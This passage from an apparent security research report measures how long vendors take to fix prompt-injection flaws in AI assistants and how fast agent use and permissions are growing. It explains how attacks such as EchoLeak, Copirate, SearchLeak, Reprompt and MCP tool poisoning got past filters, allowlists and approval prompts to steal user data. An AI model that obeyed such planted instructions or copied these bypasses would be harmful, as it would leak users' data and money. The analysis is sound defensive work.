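The second bug let a malicious web page add searches to the victim's history, which Gemini later read to personalize its answers. Google withdrew the vulnerable model. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) records that Google was still working on the problem on July 11 and sent details of the fix on July 25, so the repair happened between those dates. In the third bug, Gemini put a user's saved information into the address of a page it fetched. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* gives the firmest end date in the table, because Tenable retried the attack the day after Google announced the repair and it no longer worked.

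The Copirate case shows why vulnerability databases are a poor source for measuring lags. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a security researcher's blog post, dates the report of the bug to October 16, 2025. The bug's entry in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, is MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). It shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on January 21, 2026 and published the entry on March 19. Measuring from the date Microsoft reserved the number would give a lag of 43 days instead of 140.

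SearchLeak, another attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, is missing from the table for a similar reason. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft assigned the attack a CVE number on June 4, 2026. The security firm Varonis published the attack 11 days later in *SearchLeak* (2026) but did not say when it had told Microsoft.

The median lag of the eight repairs is between 111 and 138 days, or about four months, depending on the uncertain dates. Security researchers commonly give makers of ordinary software 90 days to fix a bug before publishing it, and Tenable seems to have planned something similar for the search-history bug. Only two of the eight repairs were certainly finished within 90 days. Gruss also put EchoLeak's five months at the very high end for such a problem.

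That result is disappointing for hosted assistants, which should have an advantage over ordinary software. When Microsoft changes Copilot on its own servers, it protects everyone at once. Makers of ordinary software publish a patch and then wait for customers to install it, so many machines stay exposed long after the patch is released.

Gruss explained the delay with EchoLeak partly by its novelty, since Microsoft had to find the right teams and teach them about the problem. If novelty were the main cause, later repairs should have been faster. Microsoft's five repairs, in the order the flaws were reported, took 123–181, 90–150, 135, 140 and 230–260 days, which shows no improvement. The evidence is weak, because five published cases are a small, selective sample. CoSnitch needed the victim to click on a link, so Microsoft may have considered it less urgent than EchoLeak. Google's three repairs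 were mostly faster than Microsoft's, but one firm found all three flaws, and some repairs were much harder than others.

### Repaired bugs in an open class

Mitigating one bug quickly means little if the same mechanism soon works again through a slightly different route. For example, researchers have kept finding new ways to steal data through Microsoft's assistants.

The blog Embrace The Red reported in 2023 that Bing Chat could leak data through images. A planted instruction made the assistant include an image in its answer, with private information in the image's web address. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the server at that address. Microsoft was the first vendor to fix the problem, followed by the makers of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and many other products.

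This kind of theft returned in 2025 with EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim got past each of Microsoft's barriers. A classifier scanned incoming mail for instructions to an AI, so Aim worded the email as if it were addressed to the human recipient. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers but missed an alternative way of writing them. The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other page on request. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would have stopped the attack but left the others available for a new one.

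Copirate used fonts instead of images because Copilot's list of approved addresses was even more permissive for fonts. SearchLeak used an image again and passed the request through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Copilot's filter neutralized the image only after the browser had begun to load it. Willison (2025) had described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. On that view, the channel for sending data out that Microsoft first closed in 2023 was open again in 2025 and 2026.

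A broader fix would restrict which addresses an assistant can open automatically. Google and OpenAI allow only those that already appear in a public index. Embrace The Red says Copilot probably hasn't adopted this check, and considers it worthwhile even though attackers can still leak small amounts of data past it.

A repair that blocks one way of sending data out can leave another open. On June 13, 2025, two days after Aim published EchoLeak, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explained that EchoLeak's image route did not apply to Gemini, because Gemini doesn't display outside images. Google was then still fixing a flaw, reported by Tenable, that let Gemini's browsing tool send out the same kind of data without displaying anything, and it finished that repair five days after the paper came out.

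The same kind of attack can also work again after a fix. Varonis's *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link to Microsoft's own website that contained a prompt for Copilot. When the victim clicked on the link, Copilot ran the prompt as if the victim had typed it. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, dates Varonis's report to August 31, 2025 and the fix to January 13, 2026. SearchLeak then used the same kind of link against the business version of Copilot. Varonis's *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another link attack on the personal version, which Microsoft patched on August 18, 2026. These attacks are closely related to indirect prompt injection but aren't strictly examples of it, because the attacker's text arrives in the user's own prompt box.

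Reprompt took 135 days to mitigate and CoSnitch took 230 to 260. If prompts hidden in links to Copilot are counted as one mechanism, it stayed open for at least 352 days. Reprompt attacked a different product from EchoLeak and SearchLeak, so The Next Web's article goes too far in concluding that each of the three attacks got around protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. The three disclosures were also spread over a year, not six months as the article states.

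Tool poisoning is a wider class of exploit that no single vendor can fix. An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol reads a description of each connected tool, written by the tool's supplier. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that instructions hidden in a description could take over the agent. In its demonstration, a tool that supposedly added two numbers made the coding agent Cursor send the user's login keys to the tool's owner. Cursor asked the user for approval, but the request didn't show the keys. A supplier could also change a description after the user had approved the tool.

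Invariant Labs proposed that agents show users full tool descriptions, refuse tools whose descriptions have changed, and limit what one supplier's tool can do to another's. Ten days later the company released a scanner that looks for poisoned tools, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). People could use it only if they had heard of the problem and installed it. Microsoft was still warning companies about poisoned descriptions on June 30, 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026). Microsoft explains that an agent can't distinguish its owner's instructions from those a tool's maintainer has slipped in.

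Someone would have to test the main products repeatedly to determine when this class of exploit is mitigated. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports tests from November 2025 of four kinds of poisoned tool on seven products, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Repeating these tests every few months, with new variants, would show when most products had become resistant. Weighting the products by their number of users would give a better estimate of when most installations were protected.

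Vendors also differ in what they count as a repair. Tenable found that an attacker could share a malicious workspace in Google's BigQuery data service and receive data that the victim requested there. Google's fix was a warning in the interface (Tenable, 2026). A warning may protect careful users, but the attack still works on anyone who ignores it. According to Embrace The Red, some of Microsoft's fixes for Copilot's memory may consist of extra model training and filtering. Such fixes would lower the attack success rate (ASR) without removing the weakness.

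Researchers can make exploit classes more useful by defining them narrowly enough to fix. Ravia compares EchoLeak with buffer overflows, old software bugs in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once programmers treated stack overflows as a separate class, they could build a protection that stops most of them. Ravia proposes a similar category, narrower than prompt injection as a whole, for planted text that makes a model use data the text's writer has no right to see. Systems that track who may read each piece of data are already designed to prevent this kind of attack.

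### Cases without an end date

Statisticians call an open case censored because it has no final lag yet. Leaving such cases out of the average makes defenders look faster than they are, as in the queue example.

A survival curve avoids this by estimating the share of cases still open at each age. In an invented example, a researcher follows six exploit classes. Developers closed three after two, four and six months. The other three are still open after three, nine and twelve months. The closed classes have an average lag of four months.

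The usual method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, updates the estimate each time a class closes. If *n* classes are open and under observation just before that moment, and *d* of them close, the estimated share still open is multiplied by

1 − *d*/*n*

| Months since discovery | Open and under observation | Closed | Factor | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
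| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 42% |

The class that the researcher has followed for three months counts as open at month two but drops out before month four, because nobody yet knows whether it will still be open then. The curve falls below 50% at month six, so the estimated median lag is six months, two months longer than the four-month average. The average also doesn't show that 42% of classes are still open at six months.

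The method assumes that classes observed for only a short time are otherwise like the rest. That is reasonable when they are simply newer, but less reasonable for published case records, because many researchers wait for the repair before they publish, as Aim did with EchoLeak. A bug that a vendor never repairs may then never appear in the record, and the method cannot correct for missing cases. Publishing on a fixed date, whether or not the vendor has finished the repair, would reduce this bias. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because researchers have less reason to write about a bug that was repaired in two days, and vendors rarely publish the bugs their own staff find.

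The median lag can't be estimated for whole classes of exploit. Indirect prompt injection has been open since 2023. Leaks through automatically loaded web addresses also date from 2023, and SearchLeak used one in 2026. Tool poisoning had been open for 455 days when Microsoft issued its warning. None of the three has closed, so the curve's estimate of the share still open stays at 100%. Any average lag a vendor reports for prompt injection must therefore refer to individual bugs or very narrow classes.

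### Time to saturation

Benchmarks provide a different measure of lag, the time from the publication of a set of attacks until leading models resist nearly all of them. Anyone with access to the attacks can measure this without relying on a vendor's correspondence.

AgentDojo appeared in June 2024. By October 2025, Nasr and colleagues had found that its fixed message never worked against GPT-5 Mini, so the time to saturation was at most 16 months.

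How quickly the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark was saturated depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. The competition that supplied its attacks ended in April 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had an attack success rate just under 5% for a single attempt on what was probably this benchmark. With a threshold of 5%, ART was therefore saturated for one attempt in under eight months, but an attacker with 100 attempts still usually succeeded. Anthropic decided to retire the benchmark in mid-2026, so Claude models took at most about 15 months to reach near-perfect scores.

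The attacks in the newer indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark worked on models from early 2026. By July, Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.0% within 15 attempts, which suggests saturation in about half a year. GPT-5.6 Sol, from another developer, still had an ASR of 20%, which is far from saturation. A published time to saturation should therefore specify the ASR threshold, the number of attempts allowed and how many developers' models must meet the threshold.

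These times seem to be getting shorter, from 16 months to about half a year. But the thresholds and budgets differ, and developers received many of the attacks from Gray Swan's competitions directly, so the drop doesn't establish that they are repairing exploit classes almost three times as fast.

A benchmark can saturate quickly even though models remain vulnerable to the class of attack it tests. GPT-5 Mini resisted the attack message in AgentDojo, but failed once Nasr and colleagues let an attacker revise the message. Time to saturation measures how quickly developers learn to resist known attacks. A better measure of the time to mitigate a whole class would run from when a set of attacks appears until a capable attacker can no longer adapt them to the newest models.

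### The vendors' own repair programs

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google finds and mitigates attacks on Gemini in Gmail, Docs and its other office products. Google searches for new attacks itself, through human and automated red-teaming, and also learns of them from outside researchers, whom it rewards, and from public reports. Its staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new, record its technique and effect in a catalog, and assign someone to deal with it.

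In an urgent case, Google can then change a setting, for example to block a pattern of text or a combination of tools. Gavish calls these changes "point fixes" and says they take effect faster than retraining a model. Meanwhile, software generates variants of the attack. Google uses some of them to retrain its filters and Gemini itself, and holds others back to test whether the new defenses work on texts that weren't used in training. A point fix is roughly equivalent to repairing a single bug, while retraining is meant to cover more of the class.

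This process would produce good data on the time from exploit to mitigation, but Google doesn't publish that data. Gavish reports that the program has increased the generation of synthetic attack data by 75% and lowered the success rate of attacks, but gives neither the success rate nor any repair times. The public dates for the Gemini Trifecta come from Tenable.

OpenAI described a similar loop for its Atlas browser in December 2025. It trained an automated attacker by reinforcement learning to find injections that worked on the browser's agent, then trained the agent to resist them and strengthened the safeguards around it. The announcement didn't include the dates needed to calculate how long a repair took. OpenAI's later results with GPT-Red compare versions of its models, so they don't show how long users were exposed after OpenAI learned of an attack.

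Both companies could publish their mitigation lags without helping attackers. For each entry in its catalog, a company would need to record when it learned of the attack, when the first block took effect, when a retrained defense reached users, and when new variants last succeeded. It could then release survival curves for individual bugs and for classes, including the entries that are still open but omitting the attack texts. An outside auditor would have to check a sample of the entries, because a company could shorten its reported lags by splitting one hard-to-fix class into many small bugs and closing the easy ones.

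## Usage data: how fast agents and their permissions are growing

An exploit that keeps working for four months does more harm if attackers can reach twice as many agents, or if each agent can spend more of its user's money. Most data on agent use come from the companies that sell agents, which decide what to count and when to publish. Public software registries provide some independent data, but only on tools that developers download.

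### How growth enters the harm model

Deployment can grow because people set up more agents, give each agent more work, or give each agent wider permissions. In the formula *H* = *N* × *a* × *p* × *s*, more agents raise *N*, the number of runs that read untrusted content. More work per agent also raises *N* if it means extra runs. If it means longer runs, *N* stays the same, but the agent reads more pages and emails per run, which raises *a*, the chance that a run meets an attack. Wider permissions mainly raise *s*, the average damage per successful attack, but permission to read something new, such as a shared inbox, can also raise *a*.

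These effects multiply. Suppose that in one year the number of agents doubles, each agent does 50% more runs, each run is twice as likely to encounter an attack, and the average loss per successful attack doubles. Total harm would grow twelvefold if the attack success rate (ASR) stayed the same. To keep total harm constant, developers would have to cut the ASR by about 92%. Estimates of the real growth rates have to combine data from different products and periods.

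### Millions of new agents

Meta released Muse, a personal agent that browses the web, sends emails and books travel, on September 8, 2026. On October 21, Meta's chief executive told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up a Muse agent in its first six weeks (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

Zuckerberg said that a quarter of the people who adopted Muse use it daily, which would be about 2.5 million people. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal Meta data from a few weeks after the launch, when more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. A personal agent can also work on a standing assignment without a new prompt, so neither the number of accounts nor the number of prompts is a good measure of how often agents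 run.

Muse's permissions are already broad. People connect it to their email and calendars, according to *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same call. Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts, told Meta it had never seen such activity on its connector from any other service. An agent that has this access, browses the web and sends email has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

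Osmonbekov reports that purchases through Muse average over $200, but Сизов reports that this average applies only to a little over a quarter of the engaged users who bought something. The typical purchase, and with it the money at stake in an ordinary run, could therefore be much smaller than $200.

OpenAI launched its competing agents, called Dots, on September 29. *dots のご紹介* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese version of the launch post, describes agents that work around the clock on their own cloud computers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Individuals had previously needed a plan that starts at $100, apart from some $20 subscribers who tested Dots in November. Dots are on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots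 to more people in ChatGPT*.

Dots can send email and make purchases, and their permissions grew along with their audience. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that they can now sign in to websites with passwords from the user's password manager. In the US, they can buy things through ChatGPT's Wallet once the user approves. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon get their own email addresses. Unless OpenAI restricts who can write to those addresses, strangers will have a new way to put text in front of an agent, which would raise *a*.

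Both launches show how quickly agents can reach millions of people, but they don't give a growth rate. A new product has no earlier year to compare with, and some of its users may have switched from another agent.

### More work per agent

Coding agents have been in use longer, so there is more data on how much work they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long each turn in Claude Code lasts, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

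That near doubling therefore describes a tiny share of turns, and it partly reversed after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that newcomers may have changed the mix, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work tasks. The longest turns matter for security because an agent that works for 45 minutes can read a lot of outside material while nobody is watching. Turn length is only a rough measure of how much an agent reads, since a faster model reads more in the same time.

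Turn length grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users were giving existing models more freedom as their trust grew. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people currently give them. If so, exposure could keep growing even without better models.

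In a study of Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users average 20 hours a week with the tool. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the share of projects that show activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

### Why capacity is not use

The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. The estimate combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs agents. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, and the difference comes largely from newer chips that are better suited to agents.

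If the number of runs had also grown 4.6 times, with the same chance of attack per run and the same damage per successful attack, developers would have needed to cut the ASR by 78% that year to keep total harm constant. But capacity measures how much the chips could do if they ran only agents. Companies also use them for training and ordinary chat, and some chips sit idle. The number of runs can also grow more slowly than capacity if each run gets longer, or faster if companies move chips from chatbots to agents.

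Better software can increase use without new chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that Dots were at first limited to the expensive plan partly because they need so much computing, and OpenAI credits efficiency gains for the wider release. Сизов quotes Zuckerberg as saying that Meta is building enough capacity to serve more than a billion people over the next few years, about a hundred times the number who had set up Muse by October.

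Capacity would track use more closely if chips were scarce. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage if current trends continue, especially for agents, and predicts that everyday users will move to smaller, cheaper models. The shortage would slow the growth of *N*, but the move to smaller models might raise *p*. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, attacks succeeded more often against the small Claude Haiku 4.5 than against the larger Opus 4.5.

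### From tools that read to tools that act

The longest public data series on permissions covers the Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting tools to agents. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) tracks the protocol from its release in November 2024 to February 2026. Stein, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 19,388 public servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry. These servers are small programs that offer tools to agents, and together they contained 177,436 tools.

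Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools only read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen human experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with 81% of these labels. Stein then weighted the tools by monthly downloads from two software registries, which had data for 3,854 of the servers. The series marked with an asterisk below start in January 2025, and the others start in November 2024.

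| | Start | February 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools* | 4,888 | about 177,000 | 36 |
| Monthly server downloads* | 80,000 | 14 million | 175 |
| Servers that can make payments* | 47 | 1,578 | 34 |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% | 65% | 2.4 |
| Action tools from registered companies, share of downloads | 21% | 71% | 3.4 |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% | 50% | 1.2 |

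The share of action tools more than doubled, mainly because developers changed which of the available tools they chose. Action tools make up 36% of published tools but about 65% of downloads. Programs that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove much of the increase. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same research, starts the series at 24% instead of 27%, which makes little difference to the trend.

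Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%, and most of that rise probably happened early. Over all 16 months, action tools made up 64.8% of downloads, almost exactly their share at the end. Downloads grew so much that the later months account for most of the total, so the share must already have been near 65% in the busiest months. Extending the line from 27% to 65% into 2027 would therefore be a mistake.

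General-purpose tools are a particular concern because they work in open settings such as the web, and Stein found that 94% of their downloads were of tools that can act. The agents that can do the most are therefore often the ones that read pages anyone could have written, so *a* and *s* tend to be high in the same runs.

The number of payment servers grew 34-fold in 13 months, while the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold, so payments seem to have grown about as fast as public tools overall. The absolute number of payment servers still matters, particularly because many of the new ones handle cryptocurrency, and a victim may be unable to reverse a cryptocurrency transfer.

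Download counts don't measure how often agents use tools. Each time someone sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine, it can count as another download, while a thousand calls to an installed tool add nothing to the count. Stein also has to assume that each installation uses every tool on the server equally. The data leave out ready-made connectors in products such as Claude, and 90% of downloads are of tools for software development and other IT work. The data therefore describe developers much better than office workers or shoppers.

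Other counts of the protocol's use vary widely. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that the kits for building with the protocol reached over 97 million downloads a month within its first year. Automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly, so this figure indicates even less about the number of agents than server downloads do. Some of the 175-fold growth in server downloads also came from developers who had already connected agents to tools in other ways and switched to the new protocol.

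### Permissions on paper and in force

An agent may need a person's approval each time it uses a tool that can delete files. If the person approves every request without reading it, the agent can in practice delete any file the tool can reach, and so can an attacker who controls the agent.

Around the launch of auto mode in March 2026, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people who are asked too often stop paying close attention.

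Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The mix of people who see the prompts may also have changed between March and August as some switched to auto mode. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they read something. The study with 1,053 paid testers measured fatigue more directly, and found that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

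Many users also let agents act without asking permission. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules covered a programming language such as Python, which effectively allows everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

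These figures allow a rough estimate of how much agents are permitted to do in practice. If a person reviewed every command in the other three quarters of sessions and caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, about 90% of dangerous commands would still run (25% + 75% × 86.4%), even though a person was nominally in charge of most sessions. The estimate may be too high because real users may be more careful than paid testers, or too low because it ignores users who had written rules to avoid being asked.

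Users seem to grant agents broader permissions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. These figures compare users by experience and don't show a trend over calendar time. If a product attracts many new users, the average can stay flat while each user grants more permissions every month.

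Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that they still supervise the agent, but by watching it work instead of approving each step. Watching is suited to ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong approach to a bug, because the user can correct them later. It is less effective against a prompt injection that makes the agent forward an email, because the email is sent before anyone can interrupt.

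Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by other companies' agents that use its models. About 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved, and 0.8% were irreversible. Claude made these classifications and tended to see human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones.

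The 0.8% is a share of calls, not runs. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a run of 50 calls would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.992^50). They probably cluster in certain kinds of agent, which would lower that chance. The 0.8% also covers only what agents did, whereas an attacker can use any tool the agent has, including tools its user never needed.

### Automatic approval

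Developers are increasingly replacing the person who approves an agent's actions with software. By default, Claude Code used to ask before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic offered auto mode as a preview in March, opened it to all Claude Code users in July and made it the default for many in August. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and Team plans.

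OpenAI has made similar changes. In its coding agent Codex, a second agent can judge requests to act outside the protected workspace. OpenAI says this second agent may approve even high-risk actions if the user has authorized them clearly enough. ChatGPT's "Always allow" option lets connected apps repeat supported actions without new prompts, though OpenAI doesn't offer it as a lasting permission in company-managed workspaces. Agents built for a company's workspace ask before making changes by default, but the builder can change that, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

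Whether such a change widens an agent's permissions depends on what the user did before. A user who read every prompt carefully gives up some control, while one who approved them all without reading gains a check, because auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Auto mode also sets aside rules broad enough to allow any program, so for users with such rules, the agent's permissions narrow even though it asks less often.

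Automatic approval probably also increases the amount of work done. Anthropic found that, within teams and companies that adopted auto mode, people who used it completed about 25% more code changes than people who didn't, but the most productive programmers may have been the first to switch. If auto mode did cause the increase, it raised *N* while lowering the chance that a dangerous command runs, and measuring permissions alone would miss the rise in *N*.

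### A permission measure to track

None of these series shows how often a run has the dangerous combination of access to private data or accounts, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to take an outward or irreversible action. Tool downloads don't show which tools are used in the same agent, and approval rates don't show what was at stake. A better measure would be the share of runs that have all three, with more weight given to runs with more at stake.

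For each run, let *v* be its value at stake, the most an attacker could take or destroy using the agent's tools. Let *x* be 1 if the run has the full combination and 0 if not. Let *c* be the share of the value that remains exposed after any approvals and containment, from 0 to 1. The weighted share is then

*R* = Σ(*x* × *c* × *v*) / Σ*v*

where Σ means adding up over all runs. The top of the fraction is the exposed value in dollars. It needs to be published too, because if the number of runs doubles and nothing else changes, *R* stays the same while the exposed value doubles.

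As an example, consider an invented small company with four kinds of agent. All of them read untrusted content.

| Agent | Runs a week | Private data or accounts | Outward or irreversible action | Value at stake per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web researcher | 400 | no | no | $20 |
| Email assistant | 300 | yes | yes, after approval | $500 |
| Coding agent | 200 | yes | yes | $2,000 |
| Shopping agent | 100 | yes | yes | $200 |

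The total value at stake is $578,000 a week. If employees check the email assistant's requests perfectly, only the coding and shopping agents are exposed. These two agents make up 30% of runs but 73% of the value, because the coding agent can reach so much. The next table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Situation | Exposed value per week | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Employees catch every bad email request | $420,000 | 73% |
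| Employees miss 86.4%, like Anthropic's testers | $549,600 | 95% |
| An automated check replaces them and misses 11% | $436,500 | 76% |
| The email assistant sends without any check | $570,000 | 99% |

By this measure, removing approvals adds only four percentage points if employees were barely reading the requests. An audit of the settings alone would have put the increase at 26 points. The rates of missed requests come from a test with coding commands, so a company would have to measure its own, for instance by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request that employees should refuse.

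Anyone who wanted to calculate *R* for real agents would need these data on a random sample of runs:

- every tool the agent could have used, including those it didn't call
- where each piece of text it read came from
- who or what approved its actions, and how often that reviewer catches bad requests
- the money, records and systems within its reach
- the limits in force at the time

Developers hold most of the usage data for their own products. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it can't reliably link the separate requests that another company's agent sends to Anthropic's models, so the other company would have to supply that data. Putting a dollar value on private email is guesswork, but broad value bands would be enough to show a trend if the same bands were used every year.

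The measure gives a score of zero to an agent that can only write summaries, even though planted text can still make the agent leave out an urgent deadline. *R* is also based on the worst case for each run. Most attackers don't take everything, so the exposed value is an upper limit on losses rather than a forecast.

### Counting containment

Wider permissions don't necessarily mean more risk. A developer may give an agent more freedom because its mistakes can no longer spread. OpenAI, for example, shows how a company can force Codex to stay in a sandbox, a closed-off workspace where it can read files or change only certain folders. OpenAI argues that a team of agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission, so Codex works freely inside the sandbox and needs approval only to act outside it. A risk measure that counted Codex's tools but ignored its sandbox would overstate the danger.

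In the measure above, containment lowers *c*. Suppose the invented company lets its email assistant send without any check, but moves the coding agent into a sandbox with copies of the files it needs and no open internet access. If an attacker could then reach only 5% of the value the coding agent exposed before, that agent's share drops from $400,000 to $20,000 a week. Total exposed value falls by two thirds, from $570,000 to $190,000, and *R* falls from 99% to 33%, even though the company has given its agents more freedom to act.

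A spending limit works the same way. If it lowers the amount the shopping agent can spend per run from $200 to $50, *c* is 0.25. The limit has to cover the total an attacker could spend in the run, since an agent that can make ten purchases of $50 still puts $500 at risk.

Undo is harder to count because it only works if someone notices the problem in time. If users spot 60% of wrongful deletions before the backup expires, and the backup restores 90% of what they lost, then *c* is 1 − 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.46. For stolen data, *c* stays at 1 because undo can't remove the thief's copy. Users may also rarely notice a problem, since the hijacked agents in Chen and colleagues' follow-up test usually finished the user's task too.

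A sandbox also does not protect the accounts that an agent can reach from inside it. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, and Meta promotes a protected virtual machine for Muse, so a hijacked agent may be unable to damage the user's laptop. But these agents are useful because they can reach the user's email, calendar and payment accounts, and an attacker who hijacks one can reach those accounts too. For such agents, *c* depends on the limits on each connected account.

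Containment should therefore count only where it is switched on and tested. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and some users skip them for that reason. Testers can insert the attacker's tool call themselves, as in *Bounded Agents*, and measure the damage. They would need to repeat the test regularly, because companies loosen limits when customers run into them. In Muse's first week, according to Osmonbekov, Meta had to ask its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits because people were buying more than expected. Those limits probably applied to Meta's total volume rather than to individual users, but companies would face the same pressure to raise a user's own spending cap.

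## Field evidence: observed attacks, incidents, audits and surveys

Tests show what an attacker could do to an agent, and the value at stake in a run sets only an upper limit on what the attacker could take. Evidence from actual use could show how often agents encounter planted instructions (*a* in the harm formula) and how often those instructions work. Researchers have begun counting planted text on web pages and in documents, but successful hijackings are much harder to count.

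### Planted instructions on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 web pages, or about eight pages per million scanned. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, scanning 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches to discard tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

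An agent that read 50 random pages from that archive per run would encounter an injection in about one run in 2,500. Real agents don't choose pages at random, so their rate could be lower or higher. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, which agents probably visit more often, but an attacker can put a page where a particular search will find it.

Most of these injections were not meant to steal from anyone. The researchers added 3,312 found through two other search services and sorted the total of 15,387 by purpose, though some had more than one.

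| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI's output, mostly by demanding garbage text | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Exposing visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
| Replacing the AI's task, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Site operators wrote about four fifths of the Common Crawl injections, many of them to stop programs from copying their content, so counting all 15,387 as attacks on users would exaggerate the threat. The threat is still larger than the 13 attempted thefts, because the disruptive group includes 157 attempts to make an agent run commands, such as ones that delete files.

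Many injections stay online for a long time. Of the pages that had an injection in October 2025 and an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection in the archived copy. This doesn't show whether the total is growing, because the comparison leaves out pages whose owners removed an injection before October 2025.

Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year, but two dates are weak evidence of a trend. Google published no counts and didn't say whether it had adjusted for the size of each edition. Editions vary between two and three billion pages, so a larger one in February could account for the whole rise.

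The attacks Google found were mostly crude: few used the data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and many looked like pranks or experiments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although it interpreted templates shared between sites as a sign of organized tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of injections. But four of the ten most widespread templates each appeared on a single site, so some of the repetition comes from one owner adding the same text to every page.

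*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

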